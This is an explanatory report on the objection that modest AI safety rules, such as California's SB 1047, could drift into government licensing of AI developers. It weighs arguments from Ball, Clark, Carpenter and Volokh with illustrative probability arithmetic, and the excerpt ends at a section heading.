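# The "Trojan horse" objection to AI safety regulation: could early safety rules grow into licensing of AI developers?

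## What the objection claims, and the regulatory powers it concerns

The "Trojan horse" objection to AI safety regulation is the argument that a modest first rule for AI developers opens the way to a system in which companies need the government's permission to build advanced AI. People who make the argument may have little against the first rule itself. Much of the early dispute concerned California's Senate Bill 1047, which the state legislature passed in 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *In Support of SB 1047*, called its contents mild. A company that spent more than $100 million on training a model had to notify the government and submit a safety plan, employees who raised safety concerns got legal protection, and a company that neglected reasonable precautions could face a lawsuit if its AI then caused a catastrophe. Nothing in that list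 lets an official forbid anyone to build a model. The worry is about the years after such a law takes effect, and it runs in four steps:

1. A legislature passes a narrow safety rule and creates an agency to run it.
2. The agency gathers expertise and earns public trust, so politicians turn to it whenever a new concern about AI comes up.
3. The legislature widens the agency's mandate (the tasks and powers that a statute gives it), or the agency stretches the mandate by reading the statute broadly.
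4. The wider powers come to include a say over who may build advanced AI.

Suppose, for illustration, that the law has passed and that each of the three later steps has a 70% chance once the step before it has happened. The chance that all three happen is then about 34%. A critic who accepts that figure can still oppose the first rule, because a one-in-three chance of a bad and lasting outcome may outweigh what the rule achieves. A defender needs to show only that one of the steps is unlikely. If the last step has a 10% chance instead of 70%, the total falls to about 5%.

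In Greek legend, the Trojans hauled a wooden horse into their city, believing it was an offering, and enemy soldiers hidden inside opened the gates that night. In the objection, the offering is a small, respectable safety rule and the soldiers are the licensing powers. "Trojan horse" is this report's label for the argument, not a quotation from one of its proponents. Aaronson, who rejects the argument, describes it as the idea that the bill is a "stalking horse", after the animal a hunter hides behind while approaching game.

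Dean Ball, a policy writer, argues in Hyperdimensional's *The Political Economy of AI Regulation* that a regulator of AI models will gradually become a regulator of much else, however good the intentions behind it. Aaronson thinks this fear is overstated, and Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI Safety Bill* likewise describes some of the claims about the bill's proposed regulator as hyperbole. Others openly support licensing, including the campaign group ControlAI and Gregory Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*.

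### Frontier models, compute thresholds and open weights

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) used the term more narrowly, for a highly capable model, adaptable to many tasks, that *could* have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. They chose "could" because many precautions must be in place before anyone knows what a model can do. They conceded that their definition was too imprecise for a statute, and suggested that regulators might start with models trained using a very large amount of computation.

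That suggestion leads to the compute threshold, a legal cut-off based on the amount of calculation used in training. The unit is the floating-point operation, a single step of arithmetic. A common rule of thumb estimates the total by multiplying the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text, and then by six. Larkspur, an imaginary start-up with forty employees, plans to train a model with one trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens. The estimated total is 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, so a law with its threshold at 10²⁶ covers the model. If Larkspur cuts the text to 15 trillion tokens, the total falls to 9 × 10²⁵ and the law does not apply, though the two models may behave much alike.

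A company can calculate compute in advance, but compute is a rough measure of danger. Newsom warned in his veto message, quoted in *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the ones SB 1047 targeted, or more so. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) adds that much of a system's ability now comes from the software built around a model and the computing power used to run it. A compute threshold therefore needs revising, and someone must have the power to revise it. Ball noticed that one version of SB 1047 let the new agency revise the threshold for fine-tuned models, which are existing models trained further for a particular purpose.

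An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, the developer publishes so that anyone can run or modify it. Publication is hard to undo, and the developer no longer controls the safeguards afterward. According to Anton Leicht's *Locked Down*, US officials recently accepted the release of Anthropic's Fable 5 because of its classifiers, filters that made the model refuse dangerous requests. Leicht argues that this approach can never work for open models. Suppose that Larkspur hopes to publish its weights. That choice matters a great deal, but only under the heavier forms of regulation.

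### From disclosure to the developer licence

The fullest comparison of the available regulatory tools, *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* by Guha, Lawrence and colleagues at Stanford, examines disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing. Its licensing category includes both permission to release a particular model and permission for a company to operate at all. Separating these two kinds of permission is useful for the Trojan horse argument and gives a ladder of five tools.

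Under a disclosure rule, Larkspur must publish or report information such as its safety plan and the results of its tests for dangerous abilities. It doesn't need permission to build or release a model, but the state can fine it for failing to disclose or for making a false statement. The rule doesn't legally bar any developer, but the paperwork is a greater burden for a company of forty people than for one of four thousand. Guha and colleagues note that securities law has lighter reporting tiers for smaller companies. The reliability of disclosures also depends on how well they are checked. Guha and colleagues cite the Government Accountability Office's conclusion that the accuracy of about 500,000 American food labels would depend largely on the food industry.

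Registration is a duty to tell the government that one is building or operating a covered model. Larkspur files a form with the model's size, design and training data. An official cannot reject the form, but most of the proposals that Guha and colleagues reviewed would ban the use of unregistered models. That would shut out developers who cannot or will not identify themselves, such as a loose group of volunteers working on an open model. The government may not enforce the ban, however. Sponsors of clinical trials, for example, must record their results in a federal database, but a study of one sample of trials found that almost 55% broke the reporting rules, and officials avoided punishing anyone.

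In an independent audit, an outside body checks whether Larkspur meets its own safety standards or the law's. Larkspur has to open its records and, in most versions, pay for the audit. The state's power to refuse is indirect. It can decide who qualifies as an auditor and penalise a company that fails, but Larkspur's model may already be on sale by then. A developer that can't afford or find an auditor can't meet an audit requirement. Guha and colleagues wrote in 2023 that no federal agency had the position or resources to audit AI, and that there was no technical consensus on what an auditor should measure. Financial auditing, by contrast, has settled standards for both the company's figures and the auditor's work.

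Release approval, also called preclearance, lets officials block the release of a particular model. Larkspur may train what it likes, but it must submit the finished model and wait for an authority to approve its release. If the authority refuses, Larkspur can change the model or train another. This would give governments a power they lacked in the case described in Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed*. Anthropic chose to hold back Claude Mythos Preview, a model reportedly able to find and exploit flaws in every major operating system, but no government could have stopped the company from releasing it.

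Delay is the main burden for a firm like Larkspur. The US Food and Drug Administration took a median of 10.1 months over standard drug applications in 2018, according to Guha and colleagues, who doubt that such timelines suit frontier models. A start-up relying on a single investment may not last that long without a product. Developers also update their models often, and somebody has to decide which updates need a new application. *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that firms such as Anthropic and OpenAI can absorb these burdens far more easily than newcomers. Larkspur's plan to publish its weights would probably fail at this level of regulation, because an open model cannot qualify if approval depends on safeguards that the developer keeps running after release.

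A developer licence applies to the company, which must have it before training a model. To get one, Larkspur has to show, for instance, that it can protect its model from theft and assess the risks of a training run. The state can refuse the application or withdraw the licence later. Withdrawal would end all of Larkspur's frontier work at once, whereas refusing a release stops one model. Anyone without a licence is barred from this work, including a university laboratory that never meant to release anything. Anderljung and colleagues raise licensing as an option for deployment and only "potentially" for development. The argument for licensing development is that a model can leak, or do damage inside the company that built it, before any release. Jeremy Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, argues that licensing would concentrate power in ways that society could not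 sustain.

The largest step on this ladder is from the audit to release approval, because from that point on Larkspur needs permission to go ahead, rather than being free to do so and answer for the consequences. But the objection predicts control over who may build AI, and only the developer licence gives that control. Critics who use "licensing" for both release approval and the developer licence make that outcome look closer than it is.

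Guha and colleagues sort their four tools by three features, with the warning that the classification is approximate:

| | Disclosure | Registration | Audit | Licensing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the public information | Yes | No | No | Maybe |
| Involves government review or approval | No | Limited | Yes | Yes |
| Applies before the model reaches the market | No | Yes | No | Yes |

Their most useful finding for this dispute is that the categories overlap. A disclosure duty with extraordinary costs works as a licensing scheme or a ban, because only a few developers can afford to comply. American pesticide "registration" is effectively a licence, since the Environmental Protection Agency weighs costs and benefits before it approves a product. An agency could therefore move to a stricter category of regulation while its power kept the same name. Companies may also come to need official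 consent in practice even though no law requires it, which is known as de facto licensing. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) applies that description to a federal testing programme for frontier models that was officially voluntary.

### Disguise, drift and easier passage

Some critics allege a plot, as the image of the horse suggests. According to Fortune (2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen holds that onerous compliance rules are meant to stifle competition. *The Federal AI Moat*, published in the partisan newsletter The Dossier, attacks a proposal for federal audits as "a moat, dressed in safety language". Both allege regulatory capture, in which the firms or interest groups that a regulator affects steer its decisions. In Aaronson's stalking horse version, the suspects are instead people who fear an AI catastrophe and would, on this view, use any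 foothold to kill the industry.

The charge of disguise is a claim about motives, so it needs evidence of what people privately intended. Showing that large companies would gain from a rule isn't enough. AEI's writer, who regards pre-release approval as a barrier to start-ups, still accepts that OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman was sincere about safety when he asked the Senate for licensing in 2023. The charge also doesn't fit ControlAI, which has published its plan for a licensing regulator.

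Drift requires no bad faith. The first rule has no hidden purpose, but the agency grows anyway because it looks for more work and because groups threatened by AI put pressure on it. This is the core of Ball's argument. A related idea is the ratchet, in which powers are easier to add than to remove. Ball's preferred protection, set out with the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, is preemption, in which federal law displaces state law, so that states could not regulate AI models as such. Drift is easier to test than disguise because other regulators also began with narrow tasks and left records of what happened next.

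The weakest claim, and the easiest to support, is that a first rule makes licensing easier to adopt later. Guha and colleagues describe registration as infrastructure for other regulation, and note that governments often make it a precondition for a licence, as the United States does for arms exporters. Some supporters welcome this effect. The first reader to comment on Aaronson's post wanted SB 1047 passed despite its flaws, so that the next law could build on it. In Britain, ControlAI proposes to turn the AI Security Institute, which the government set up in 2023 to study advanced AI, into a regulator with enforcement powers. This is a smaller step than it would be if the expert body did not already exist.

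Even if a first rule makes licensing easier, licensing may still be unlikely, and the comparison has to include what would happen without that rule. One reader of Ball's essay, who shared his concerns, feared that a scandal in a state with no AI law would produce a law broader and worse than SB 1047.

These claims call for different remedies. A critic worried only about drift might accept a tightly written statute that denies the agency any power to refuse. That statute would not satisfy a critic who objects to easier passage, since a well-kept register of developers would be just as useful to a later legislature that wanted to license them.

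## The case for the worry: how a limited safety regulator could grow

Ball has written the most detailed account of how drift might happen. His 2024 essay in Hyperdimensional uses the Frontier Model Division, the agency proposed in SB 1047, as its example, though he meant the reasoning to apply to any regulator of AI models. He assumes that over ten to twenty years, and perhaps sooner, AI will clash with the economic interests of politically influential groups such as doctors, lawyers and teachers. He also assumes that regulators come under pressure from those groups and from politicians who answer to them. Few people would dispute either assumption, but his conclusion is much stronger. He suspects that a regulator of models "almost guarantees" that many useful applications of AI will be blocked or hindered in the long run.

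### An agency with too little to do

Ball asks the reader to imagine working at the new agency. Under the bill, its staff would receive and file safety paperwork from AI companies, with no authority to approve or reject a model. If people were using AI to make new bioweapons and launch huge cyberattacks, the FBI and the state attorney general would take over much of the work. If no such catastrophe were in sight, the staff would have little to do besides filing. Ball argues that they would have time to spare either way, and that they would look for something to police because they would want to prove their own worth and the agency's.

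Ball gives too little attention to a future in which AI proves dangerous. The FBI pursues people who plan or carry out attacks, whereas a safety plan covers what a developer does beforehand, so a run of AI-assisted attacks would give the officials who read those plans more work. The agency would therefore be idle only if catastrophic risks stayed rare, an assumption Ball openly makes for the sake of argument. That assumption was harder to make by 2026. In June of that year, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Claude Mythos Preview had put the danger to cybersecurity beyond doubt and that biological risks might soon follow. Officials with models like that to examine would have less time for side projects. They might still ask for wider powers, but they would want them to deal with the danger they were hired to address, and that would lead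 toward release approval more directly than the path Ball describes.

In the story, the side project is schooling. Parents start to teach their children at home with AI, or choose private schools that use AI to cut costs. Public schools lose pupils and then staff. California's teachers' unions, among the most powerful political groups in the state, treat this as an emergency. The AI tutors run on the same general-purpose models that the agency oversees, because Ball expects large general models to beat specialised ones. The agency has no authority over education, but it has the state's expertise on these models. Legislators and union officials therefore ask it whether the tutors are biased, whether they follow the state curriculum, and what happens if a child asks one how to make a bomb.

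The people asking the questions also influence the agency's budget. An official who wants the same funding next year has a reason to look cooperative, even if nobody makes a threat. This step needs no new law, and it could happen whether catastrophic risks are rare or common.

In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Ball said he still held the worry, and he pointed to laws in Nevada and Illinois that bar chatbots from providing mental health services, which he regards as interest-group politics. Those laws are some evidence for his assumption that professions will resist AI. They also weaken the case against a model regulator, because the legislatures passed them without one. A teachers' union as strong as Ball describes could likewise seek a law on AI tutors directly. A model regulator would still give the union more reach, because one demand to a developer can change the model behind many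 tutoring products. Ball also said in the interview that the politics of AI had so far been healthier than he would have predicted two years earlier.

### From a filing cabinet to a lawsuit

In Ball's account, the agency next reopens the safety paperwork. SB 1047 expected developers to give reasonable assurance that their models were safe. Best practice in AI safety changes quickly and experts disagree about what it is, so an official looking for a weakness in a filing can usually find one. Suppose Larkspur's model powers a popular tutor. The agency or the attorney general writes a stern letter about Larkspur's safety plan, then subpoenas its internal records, and perhaps sues. The complaint formally concerns catastrophic risk, but the investigation began because of the schools.

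Officials can do all of this on their own under the existing statute. A lawsuit does bring in a judge, as Ball acknowledges, and the judge may reject the agency's reading. But the letter and the subpoena cost Larkspur money before any judge rules, and a company of forty people might withdraw the tutor rather than fight.

Grateful legislators then give the agency more staff and wider authority in the next session. This requires a new statute, so opponents can contest the expansion in a public vote. Ball expects them to struggle, because by then AI will be transforming society and the accepted meaning of a "hazardous capability" will probably have changed.

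The agency could also widen its reach without a vote. In the version of SB 1047 that Ball examined, the $100 million minimum applied only to newly trained models. For a fine-tuned version of a covered model, only the compute used for the fine-tuning counted, and the agency could change that threshold at will. With a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, the law would not cover a tutor that Larkspur made by fine-tuning a covered model with 10²² operations. It would cover the tutor if the agency cut the threshold by a factor of a thousand. Ball sees no reason why the agency could not set separate thresholds for separate industries, and so cover nearly any model useful in education or legal services.

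This is the best-supported part of his argument, because it rests on the wording of a bill rather than a guess about what officials would want. The problem it identifies is also the easiest to fix. A legislature can write a fixed threshold into the statute, or let the agency raise the threshold but not lower it, though the law would then go out of date faster.

Ball's story ends with an agency that has a say over how schools and law firms use AI, and that people who benefit from present arrangements can use against their competitors. The agency still can't license developers. For that, the legislature would have to give it the power to refuse permission, and nothing in the story leads to that power in particular. The closest thing to a licence that could arise without a statute is that companies, after a few subpoenas, might start to ask the agency informally before they launch anything.

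The agency's mandate may also be too wide from the start. *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, an essay that takes the danger of human extinction seriously, makes this point through short invented scenes. In one, a federal AI agency refuses to approve a model because it is slightly worse than its predecessor at recognising people with facial tattoos or heavy piercings. The engineer who has to fix this wants to investigate abilities of the model that she finds alarming, but her manager won't give her the time. In another, a character explains that a coalition with incompatible goals created the agency, so it has procedures but no coherent purpose. Fiction can't show how often this happens, but these scenes illustrate why a safety statute may not start narrow, since the votes needed to pass it may come from people who want other things in it.

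Ball, who set out the worry most fully, has since shifted his position. In the 80,000 Hours interview he explained why he had opposed SB 1047 but supported SB 53, the California law that followed in 2025, even though it kept a compute threshold he disliked. One reason was OpenAI's o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering, which convinced him that far stronger systems were close. He still called a central government body overseeing the leading laboratories very dangerous, and preferred several private supervisory bodies that the government would charter and occasionally audit. By June 2026, in Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking*, he was calling for an act of Congress that would bind government as well as industry. He had watched the executive branch act against a model with no such law in place, and had come to see danger in the lack of a statute too.

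### Clark's ratchet

Jack Clark, an early supporter of regulating large training runs, came to a similar fear. Clark co-founded Anthropic and earlier worked at OpenAI, where he took part in the decision to hold back the full version of GPT-2, a 2019 language model. In a retrospective five years later, quoted at length in Simon Willison's *GPT-2 five years later* (2024), Clark wrote, "Policy is a ratchet and things tend to accrete over time." He argued that whatever power governments receive today is the least they will have in future, and he guaranteed that nobody would be able to take it back. He had begun to worry about several proposals, including licences to develop AI, and he offered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's apparent effect on American reactor building as a warning.

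Clark's statement contains two claims, that governments keep the powers they get and that they go on getting more. Both must be true for a disclosure rule to end in licensing. If only the first is true, the rule lasts but stays small. In a later interview, Conversations with Tyler's *Jack Clark on AI's Uneven Impact*, he said AI would meet legal obstacles in healthcare, partly because the standards for handling personal data have been so hard to update. This example shows that rules can last, but not that they grow.

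Permanence alone still matters to a legislator who is unsure what to do. If the legislature can strengthen a law later but can never weaken it, starting with a weak law is sensible. This reasoning fails where delay also does permanent harm, for instance if someone uses a model to start a pandemic before the legislature passes a stronger law. Clark combined the ratchet with a second argument, that people have a poor record of predicting when AI risks will appear and how severe they will be. That argument becomes weaker as the risks become easier to observe.

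Anthropic has since backed several safety laws. Amodei lists SB 53 in California, the RAISE Act in New York and SB 315 in Illinois, all of which concern transparency. In June 2026 he went further and proposed that outside evaluators test the largest models and that the government have the power to block a release. He would limit that power to four dangers (cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated AI research that speeds up the other three) and add protections against political favouritism. Clark does not appear to have withdrawn his own warning, but the two views are compatible. Someone who believes that powers are permanent may still grant one when the danger is plain, and will then care a great deal about its limits.

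A critic will still notice that Amodei intended the evidence from transparency laws to shape later, more binding laws. He describes transparency laws as one of several measures meant to preserve options or "tee up a fast reaction in the future", and adds that still more aggressive measures may become necessary. David Sacks, who formerly led AI policy at the White House, responded that Amodei wants a "DMV for AI" (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*), referring to the department of motor vehicles, the state office that issues driving licences.

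### How a good reputation can become authority

A competent and trusted regulator may be the riskiest kind for someone who fears growth, because legislators don't give new tasks to an agency they despise. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, developed the theory behind this in *Reputation and Power* (2007), his study of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). He argues that an agency's reputation adds to its power, which in turn supports its reputation. He told the Harvard Gazette in *Peering into gearworks of FDA* (2010) that much of the FDA's power comes from how different audiences view it. These audiences are the groups whose opinion affects what an agency can do, such as legislators, scientists, the public and the companies it regulates.

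These audiences judge different things. *Drug Kingpin*, in Issues in Science and Technology, sets out Carpenter's four components of reputation. An AI regulator would have a good performative reputation if it caught dangerous models, and a good technical reputation if its staff knew how to test models. Its procedural reputation would depend on whether it followed accepted rules, and its moral reputation on whether it showed concern for the people its decisions affect and resisted improper influence.

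Carpenter also distinguishes three kinds of power, which a former FDA employee explains in Asterisk's *Reputation FDA's Version*. Directive power is the ability to give orders, for example to recall a drug. Gatekeeping power is the ability to keep a product off the market. Conceptual power is the ability to define the terms everyone in the field uses. No statute explicitly gave the FDA conceptual power, but it settled what counts as "safety" and "efficacy" and divided drug trials into their standard phases.

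Conceptual power is the kind a modest AI office could most easily gain. Suppose a legislature gives the office only directive power. Larkspur must submit a safety plan describing its tests for dangerous abilities, but the statute doesn't define a good test, so the office's staff publish guidance. If scientists respect the guidance, other companies adopt it, and Larkspur soon designs its training runs to produce the results the staff asked for. The office still can't refuse anything, but it has shaped how companies build AI without a new law. When legislators later want to give someone a veto, the office is an obvious candidate.

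A regulator may also help create the demand for its own expansion. In Asterisk's summary, Carpenter attributes the laws that expanded the FDA's powers less to drug disasters themselves than to how the agency and its allies in Congress shaped the public account of them. A respected AI office could shape the public account of an AI accident in the same way.

Outsiders can use the reputation too. Carpenter found that politicians, companies, doctors and organised interests repeatedly invoked the FDA's image as a protector to advance their own aims. Ball's story doesn't explain why the teachers' union would approach the AI agency when it could go straight to the legislature, and Carpenter's finding supplies a reason. If the union proposes limits on AI tutors, the public may think teachers are guarding their jobs, but the same limits look like a safety measure when a trusted agency proposes them.

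Yet Ball and Carpenter describe very different agencies. The staff in Ball's account are idle, anxious about money and willing to bend a safety standard for powerful visitors. Carpenter's agency won deference largely through competence, and he treats reputation as both the main source of the FDA's power and one of its ultimate constraints. An AI office that used its catastrophic-risk filings to police homework software would lose the respect of the scientists it relies on. Reputation can also fall quickly. Asterisk reports that the share of Americans who thought the FDA did a good or excellent job of ensuring that drugs were safe and effective dropped from 61% in 2000 to 36% in 2006. Power that rests on reputation is therefore less permanent than Clark's ratchet suggests, although the FDA kept its legal veto over new drugs throughout that decline.

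That veto also limits how far the theory applies to AI. Carpenter stresses that the right to refuse a product before it reaches the market gave the FDA influence far beyond its resources, and an office that only collects documents starts without that right. The theory explains how an AI regulator might grow, but it doesn't settle whether that growth would be bad. Carpenter doesn't regard power built on reputation as illegitimate, and he argues it is plausible that a powerful agency in a democracy *should* have a reputation for trust and expertise.

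### How one rule makes the next more likely

Ball, Clark and Carpenter each describe forces that might enlarge a regulator, but none of them isolates the effect of the first rule, so it is hard to tell whether opposing that rule would help. *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), by the law professor Eugene Volokh, defines a slippery slope as any situation in which decision A, which a person might like, materially raises the probability that *others* will adopt decision B, which that person opposes. A clear line between A and B does not rule this out, because other voters, legislators and judges may not choose to stop there. Under this definition, Amodei's move from transparency laws to release approval counts as a slippery slope only if the transparency laws made his request more likely or more likely to succeed, and not if Mythos alone explains the request and its chances of success.

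Volokh's main example is the fear that gun registration will lead to confiscation. A comparable AI rule would require developers to register any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and file a safety plan. The fear is that developers would later need approval to release a model or a licence to develop one.

**Lower costs.** Volokh uses street cameras to show how a first step can make the next one cheaper. In his invented electorate, 20% of voters want no cameras, 20% want cameras without face recognition, and 60% want cameras with it. Among the voters who want cameras of either kind, 30% oppose them because installation costs too much. A proposal for simple cameras then wins 56% of the vote, while a proposal for cameras with face recognition wins only 42%. Once the simple cameras are installed, the cost objection disappears and face recognition passes with 60%. The voters who wanted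 only simple cameras have helped bring about the result they like least, even though nobody has changed their mind about surveillance.

To see whether a rule has this effect, Volokh would ask what information, tools, experience and legal power it gives the government, and what those would make easier. The AI register supplies names and model sizes. This helps the government less than a gun register does, because the leading AI developers are well-known companies, while guns sit in millions of private homes. Experience helps more. A state that has never judged a safety plan would find licensing slow, expensive and embarrassing, but after five years of reading plans it has staff who can do the work. Systematic government monitoring of what AI systems can do, which Clark still recommended in his retrospective, would also make licensing easier. A government that measures those abilities well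 has much of what it needs to decide which models to stop.

A legislature can discourage expansion by deliberately making the next step expensive. Volokh suggests, for example, buying cameras that don't work with face-recognition software. An AI statute could send the safety plans to outside auditors, so that the government never builds up its own staff to review them.

**Changed attitudes.** Most people don't have time to study AI, so they may take a law's existence as evidence that its premise is sound. Volokh gives the example of someone who assumes peyote is dangerous because Congress banned it, presumably after consulting experts. He conjectures that the effect is greatest when many voters have no firm opinion, the subject is complicated, and people trust the legal system. AI regulation fits the first two conditions well, and an agency with the reputation Carpenter describes would help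 meet the third.

Volokh explains in *The Attitude-Altering Slippery Slope and Extremeness Aversion Behavioral Effects* that a first rule can also change which option looks moderate. Release approval looks like a large step when developers have no duties. Once registration is law, the choices under discussion may be registration, release approval and a developer licence, which makes release approval the middle option. Much depends on the lesson people take from the first rule, which might be that the government should know about very large models or that building AI is a privilege the government grants and can refuse.

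**Shifted political power.** If gun registration is burdensome enough to discourage some buyers, over time fewer voters will own guns and fewer will oppose confiscation. Similarly, an AI rule could drive out small companies and publishers of open-weight models, who have the most to lose from licensing. The remaining firms have legal departments and may welcome a barrier to newcomers. A registration form would hardly drive out a company that can afford to develop a frontier model, but a costly annual audit might. Political power could also shift against licensing, since every business that comes to depend on AI gains a reason to resist restrictions. Volokh accepts that some mechanisms make decision B *less* likely.

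**Small changes.** People ignore a minor change because they are busy, and anyone who does fight it pays a social price. A person who campaigns hard against a minor restriction looks extreme or petty, according to Volokh, in *Small Change Tolerance Slippery Slopes and the Desire to Avoid Seeming Extremist*. The AI rule could change in the following way:

1. Larkspur files its safety plan on the day it releases a model.
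2. An amendment moves the deadline to 30 days before release, so that officials have time to read the plan.
3. A second amendment lets officials send questions during those 30 days.
4. A third stops the clock until Larkspur has answered to the officials' satisfaction.

After the three amendments, the disclosure rule has become a requirement for approval before release, though no single amendment looked like a licensing law. The legislature would normally have to pass each one, but if the original statute let the agency set timing and procedure, officials could make all three changes themselves. Volokh focused on legislatures and courts. He said that much of his analysis might also apply to administrative decisions, but that he had not examined them closely. Ball's threshold shows why administrative decisions matter here. An agency can make small changes more often than a legislature can,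 and fewer people are watching.

For guns, Volokh found only the cost-based routes fairly plausible, because registration lets the police know where to search and may give them legal grounds to do so. Early AI rules could probably change attitudes more, because opinions about AI regulation are less settled than opinions about guns. The evidence for that is thin, and Volokh's numerical examples show only that a slippery slope can exist, not how common such slopes are.

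### When the first rule does not work

A narrow rule may also grow because people ignore it. Some people oppose a law but, once it exists, would rather see it strictly enforced than ignored, so they vote for strict enforcement. Volokh gives the example of a marijuana ban. At first, a harsh ban has only 50% support, short of the 55% he assumes is needed to change the law. A lightly enforced ban passes with 60%, and when people ignore it, harsh enforcement also passes with 60%.

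The computer scientist Julian Togelius fears something similar for AI in *AI safety regulation threatens our digital freedoms* (2023). He argues that if the law restricts models above a certain size, researchers will reach the same abilities with several smaller models or with a method not yet invented. To remain effective, the rule would need an "ever-evolving definition" of AI, and would eventually have to cover what people do on their own laptops and phones. This argument doesn't depend on interest groups or idle officials. It does assume that lawmakers will respond to evasion by widening the law rather than abandoning it, and that ordinary devices can produce the most dangerous systems. Amodei notes that general ability has risen with computing power for over a decade, which suggests that the most capable systems will continue to come from large data centres for some time. If that changes,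 compute thresholds will fail and lawmakers will face the pressure Togelius describes.

Volokh points out in *Administration Cost Slippery Slopes* that a middle position may also collapse because it is too burdensome to run. For example, an AI office might spend most of its time deciding whether each update to an existing model counts as a new one, and then ask for a simpler rule that covers every update.

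Volokh thinks many regulations are worth adopting even though every regulation carries some risk of leading to a worse one. A rule that most people consider good may fail because enough of them fear what others will do next, a problem he calls the slippery slope inefficiency. But he defends the rule of thumb that it can be reasonable to presume against even a minor proposal when the group behind it also supports the broader one, unless the benefits are clearly large. That presumption applies to ControlAI, which openly supports licensing. Since June 2026, a critic could also apply it to Anthropic's next transparency bill, because the company openly wants the government to be able to block releases.

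## The case that the worry is overstated

Aaronson and Brookings thought that critics exaggerated the danger of SB 1047's proposed regulator. But the most developed replies to this kind of worry come from philosophers and lawyers writing about other subjects, such as assisted suicide, gun control and nuclear power. Their reasoning applies fairly well to AI, though critics of AI regulation have answers to most of it.

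### A long chain of steps

A prediction that needs several things to happen is less likely than any one of them. Suppose that a legislature has passed a disclosure rule and set up an office to run it. Five more steps might separate that rule from a developer licence:

1. The office earns a good reputation.
2. Politicians bring it problems outside its original task.
3. The legislature widens its mandate.
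4. A later amendment adds release approval.
5. Release approval grows into a developer licence.

If each of the five steps had, for example, a 60% chance once the previous step had happened, the chance of all five would be 0.6⁵, or about 8%. Every step is more likely than not, so a well-told story can feel convincing even though it will probably not come true.

The philosopher Hugh LaFollette (2005), in *Living on a Slippery Slope*, makes a similar complaint without the arithmetic. He considers the fear that physician-assisted suicide will lead doctors to kill patients wrongly. Those doctors would be different from the ones who helped the first patients to die, and nothing the first group did would compel the second. LaFollette puts the probability of that outcome at "far less than one". He observes that people who use slippery slope arguments tend to condemn the first step outright, when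 they have shown at most that it is probably wrong.

Critics who believe in a ratchet would reject the constant 60%. In their view, each step makes the next more likely, because a respected office attracts new tasks, the tasks bring more staff, and experienced staff make release approval practical. If the five chances are 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 95%, the chance of all five steps happening is about 29%. That is still less than one in three, but more than three times the roughly 8% that a constant 60% gives.

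The critics' case is also stronger over several years, because a bill that fails can return the next year. A step with a 9% chance in each annual session has a 61% chance of happening at least once in ten sessions. The chain above is also only one route to licensing, and Volokh stresses that a first rule can lead to a later one in many ways. Three independent routes with an 8% chance each would give a total of about 22%. Real routes would probably depend on the same political mood, which would make the total lower.

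None of this is close to certain. Ball treats blocked applications as nearly guaranteed, but they are an earlier step in the chain, and even two steps are 90% likely together only if each is about 95% likely.

A defender of early safety rules may also ask why a legislature that dislikes licensing would not stop before it got there. *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, a 2003 article by Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman, lists this question first among three objections to slippery slope arguments. Volokh's definition of a slippery slope already allows for this, since other people may make the later decision. But he concedes that slippery slopes are unlikely where voters are rational and well informed, and where each has one favourite position and likes the alternatives less the further they are from it. Under those conditions, a licence that is unpopular today would stay unpopular after a disclosure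 rule passed, but opinion on AI is far from that settled.

### The difference the first rule makes

Suppose that a state with a disclosure rule has a 30% chance of adopting licensing within twenty years. A critic may treat the whole 30% as the price of the rule. But licensing could also come without it, for instance after an accident, or because a group like ControlAI persuades legislators directly. The effect of the first rule is therefore a difference:

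effect of the rule = probability of licensing with the rule − probability of licensing without it

If the chance without the rule is 25%, the rule adds 5 percentage points, not 30.

The choice of measure can reverse a decision. Suppose a critic rates the harm of licensing at 100 units and the benefit of the disclosure rule at 10. If the critic attributes the full 30% chance of licensing to the rule, the expected harm is 30 units, so the critic opposes it. If the critic counts only the 5 percentage points that the rule adds, the expected harm is 5 units, and the critic should support it.

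LaFollette uses nuclear power to show that a terrible possible outcome on one side cannot settle a question alone. Opponents have real evidence that a reactor could melt down, and that evidence should count, but doing without reactors also has consequences, such as dependence on fossil fuels. For AI, the probability of harm from doing without safety rules is well above zero. In 2026 the US government used its existing export-control powers against an Anthropic model, without needing a new safety regulator. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, quoted in the latter's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of 'ad hoc' AI regulation*, called the action "horrible for the broader AI ecosystem".

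Critics can reply that several rules may together make a large difference even if each makes a small one. If four modest rules each add 5 percentage points, a 25% chance of licensing becomes 45%, and a critic who accepted each rule because its effect was small would never have objected. Similarly, one person walking on the grass does no harm, but ten thousand people ruin it. LaFollette accepts this kind of reasoning, although he doesn't class it as a slippery slope.

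The comparison should also cover timing. A first rule could bring licensing five years sooner without changing its probability, because trained staff and working procedures would already exist.

Nobody can measure either probability well. If the estimated effect of the rule is a rise of 5 points, and each probability could be wrong by 10 points in either direction, the true effect might be anything from a fall of 15 points to a rise of 25. Some of the error would cancel, since a person who overestimates the public's appetite for licensing will probably do so in both figures. Still, the method only specifies which probabilities to estimate, so a defender who says the first rule adds only 5 points is guessing, and so is a critic who says it adds 30.

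### Laws written after a disaster

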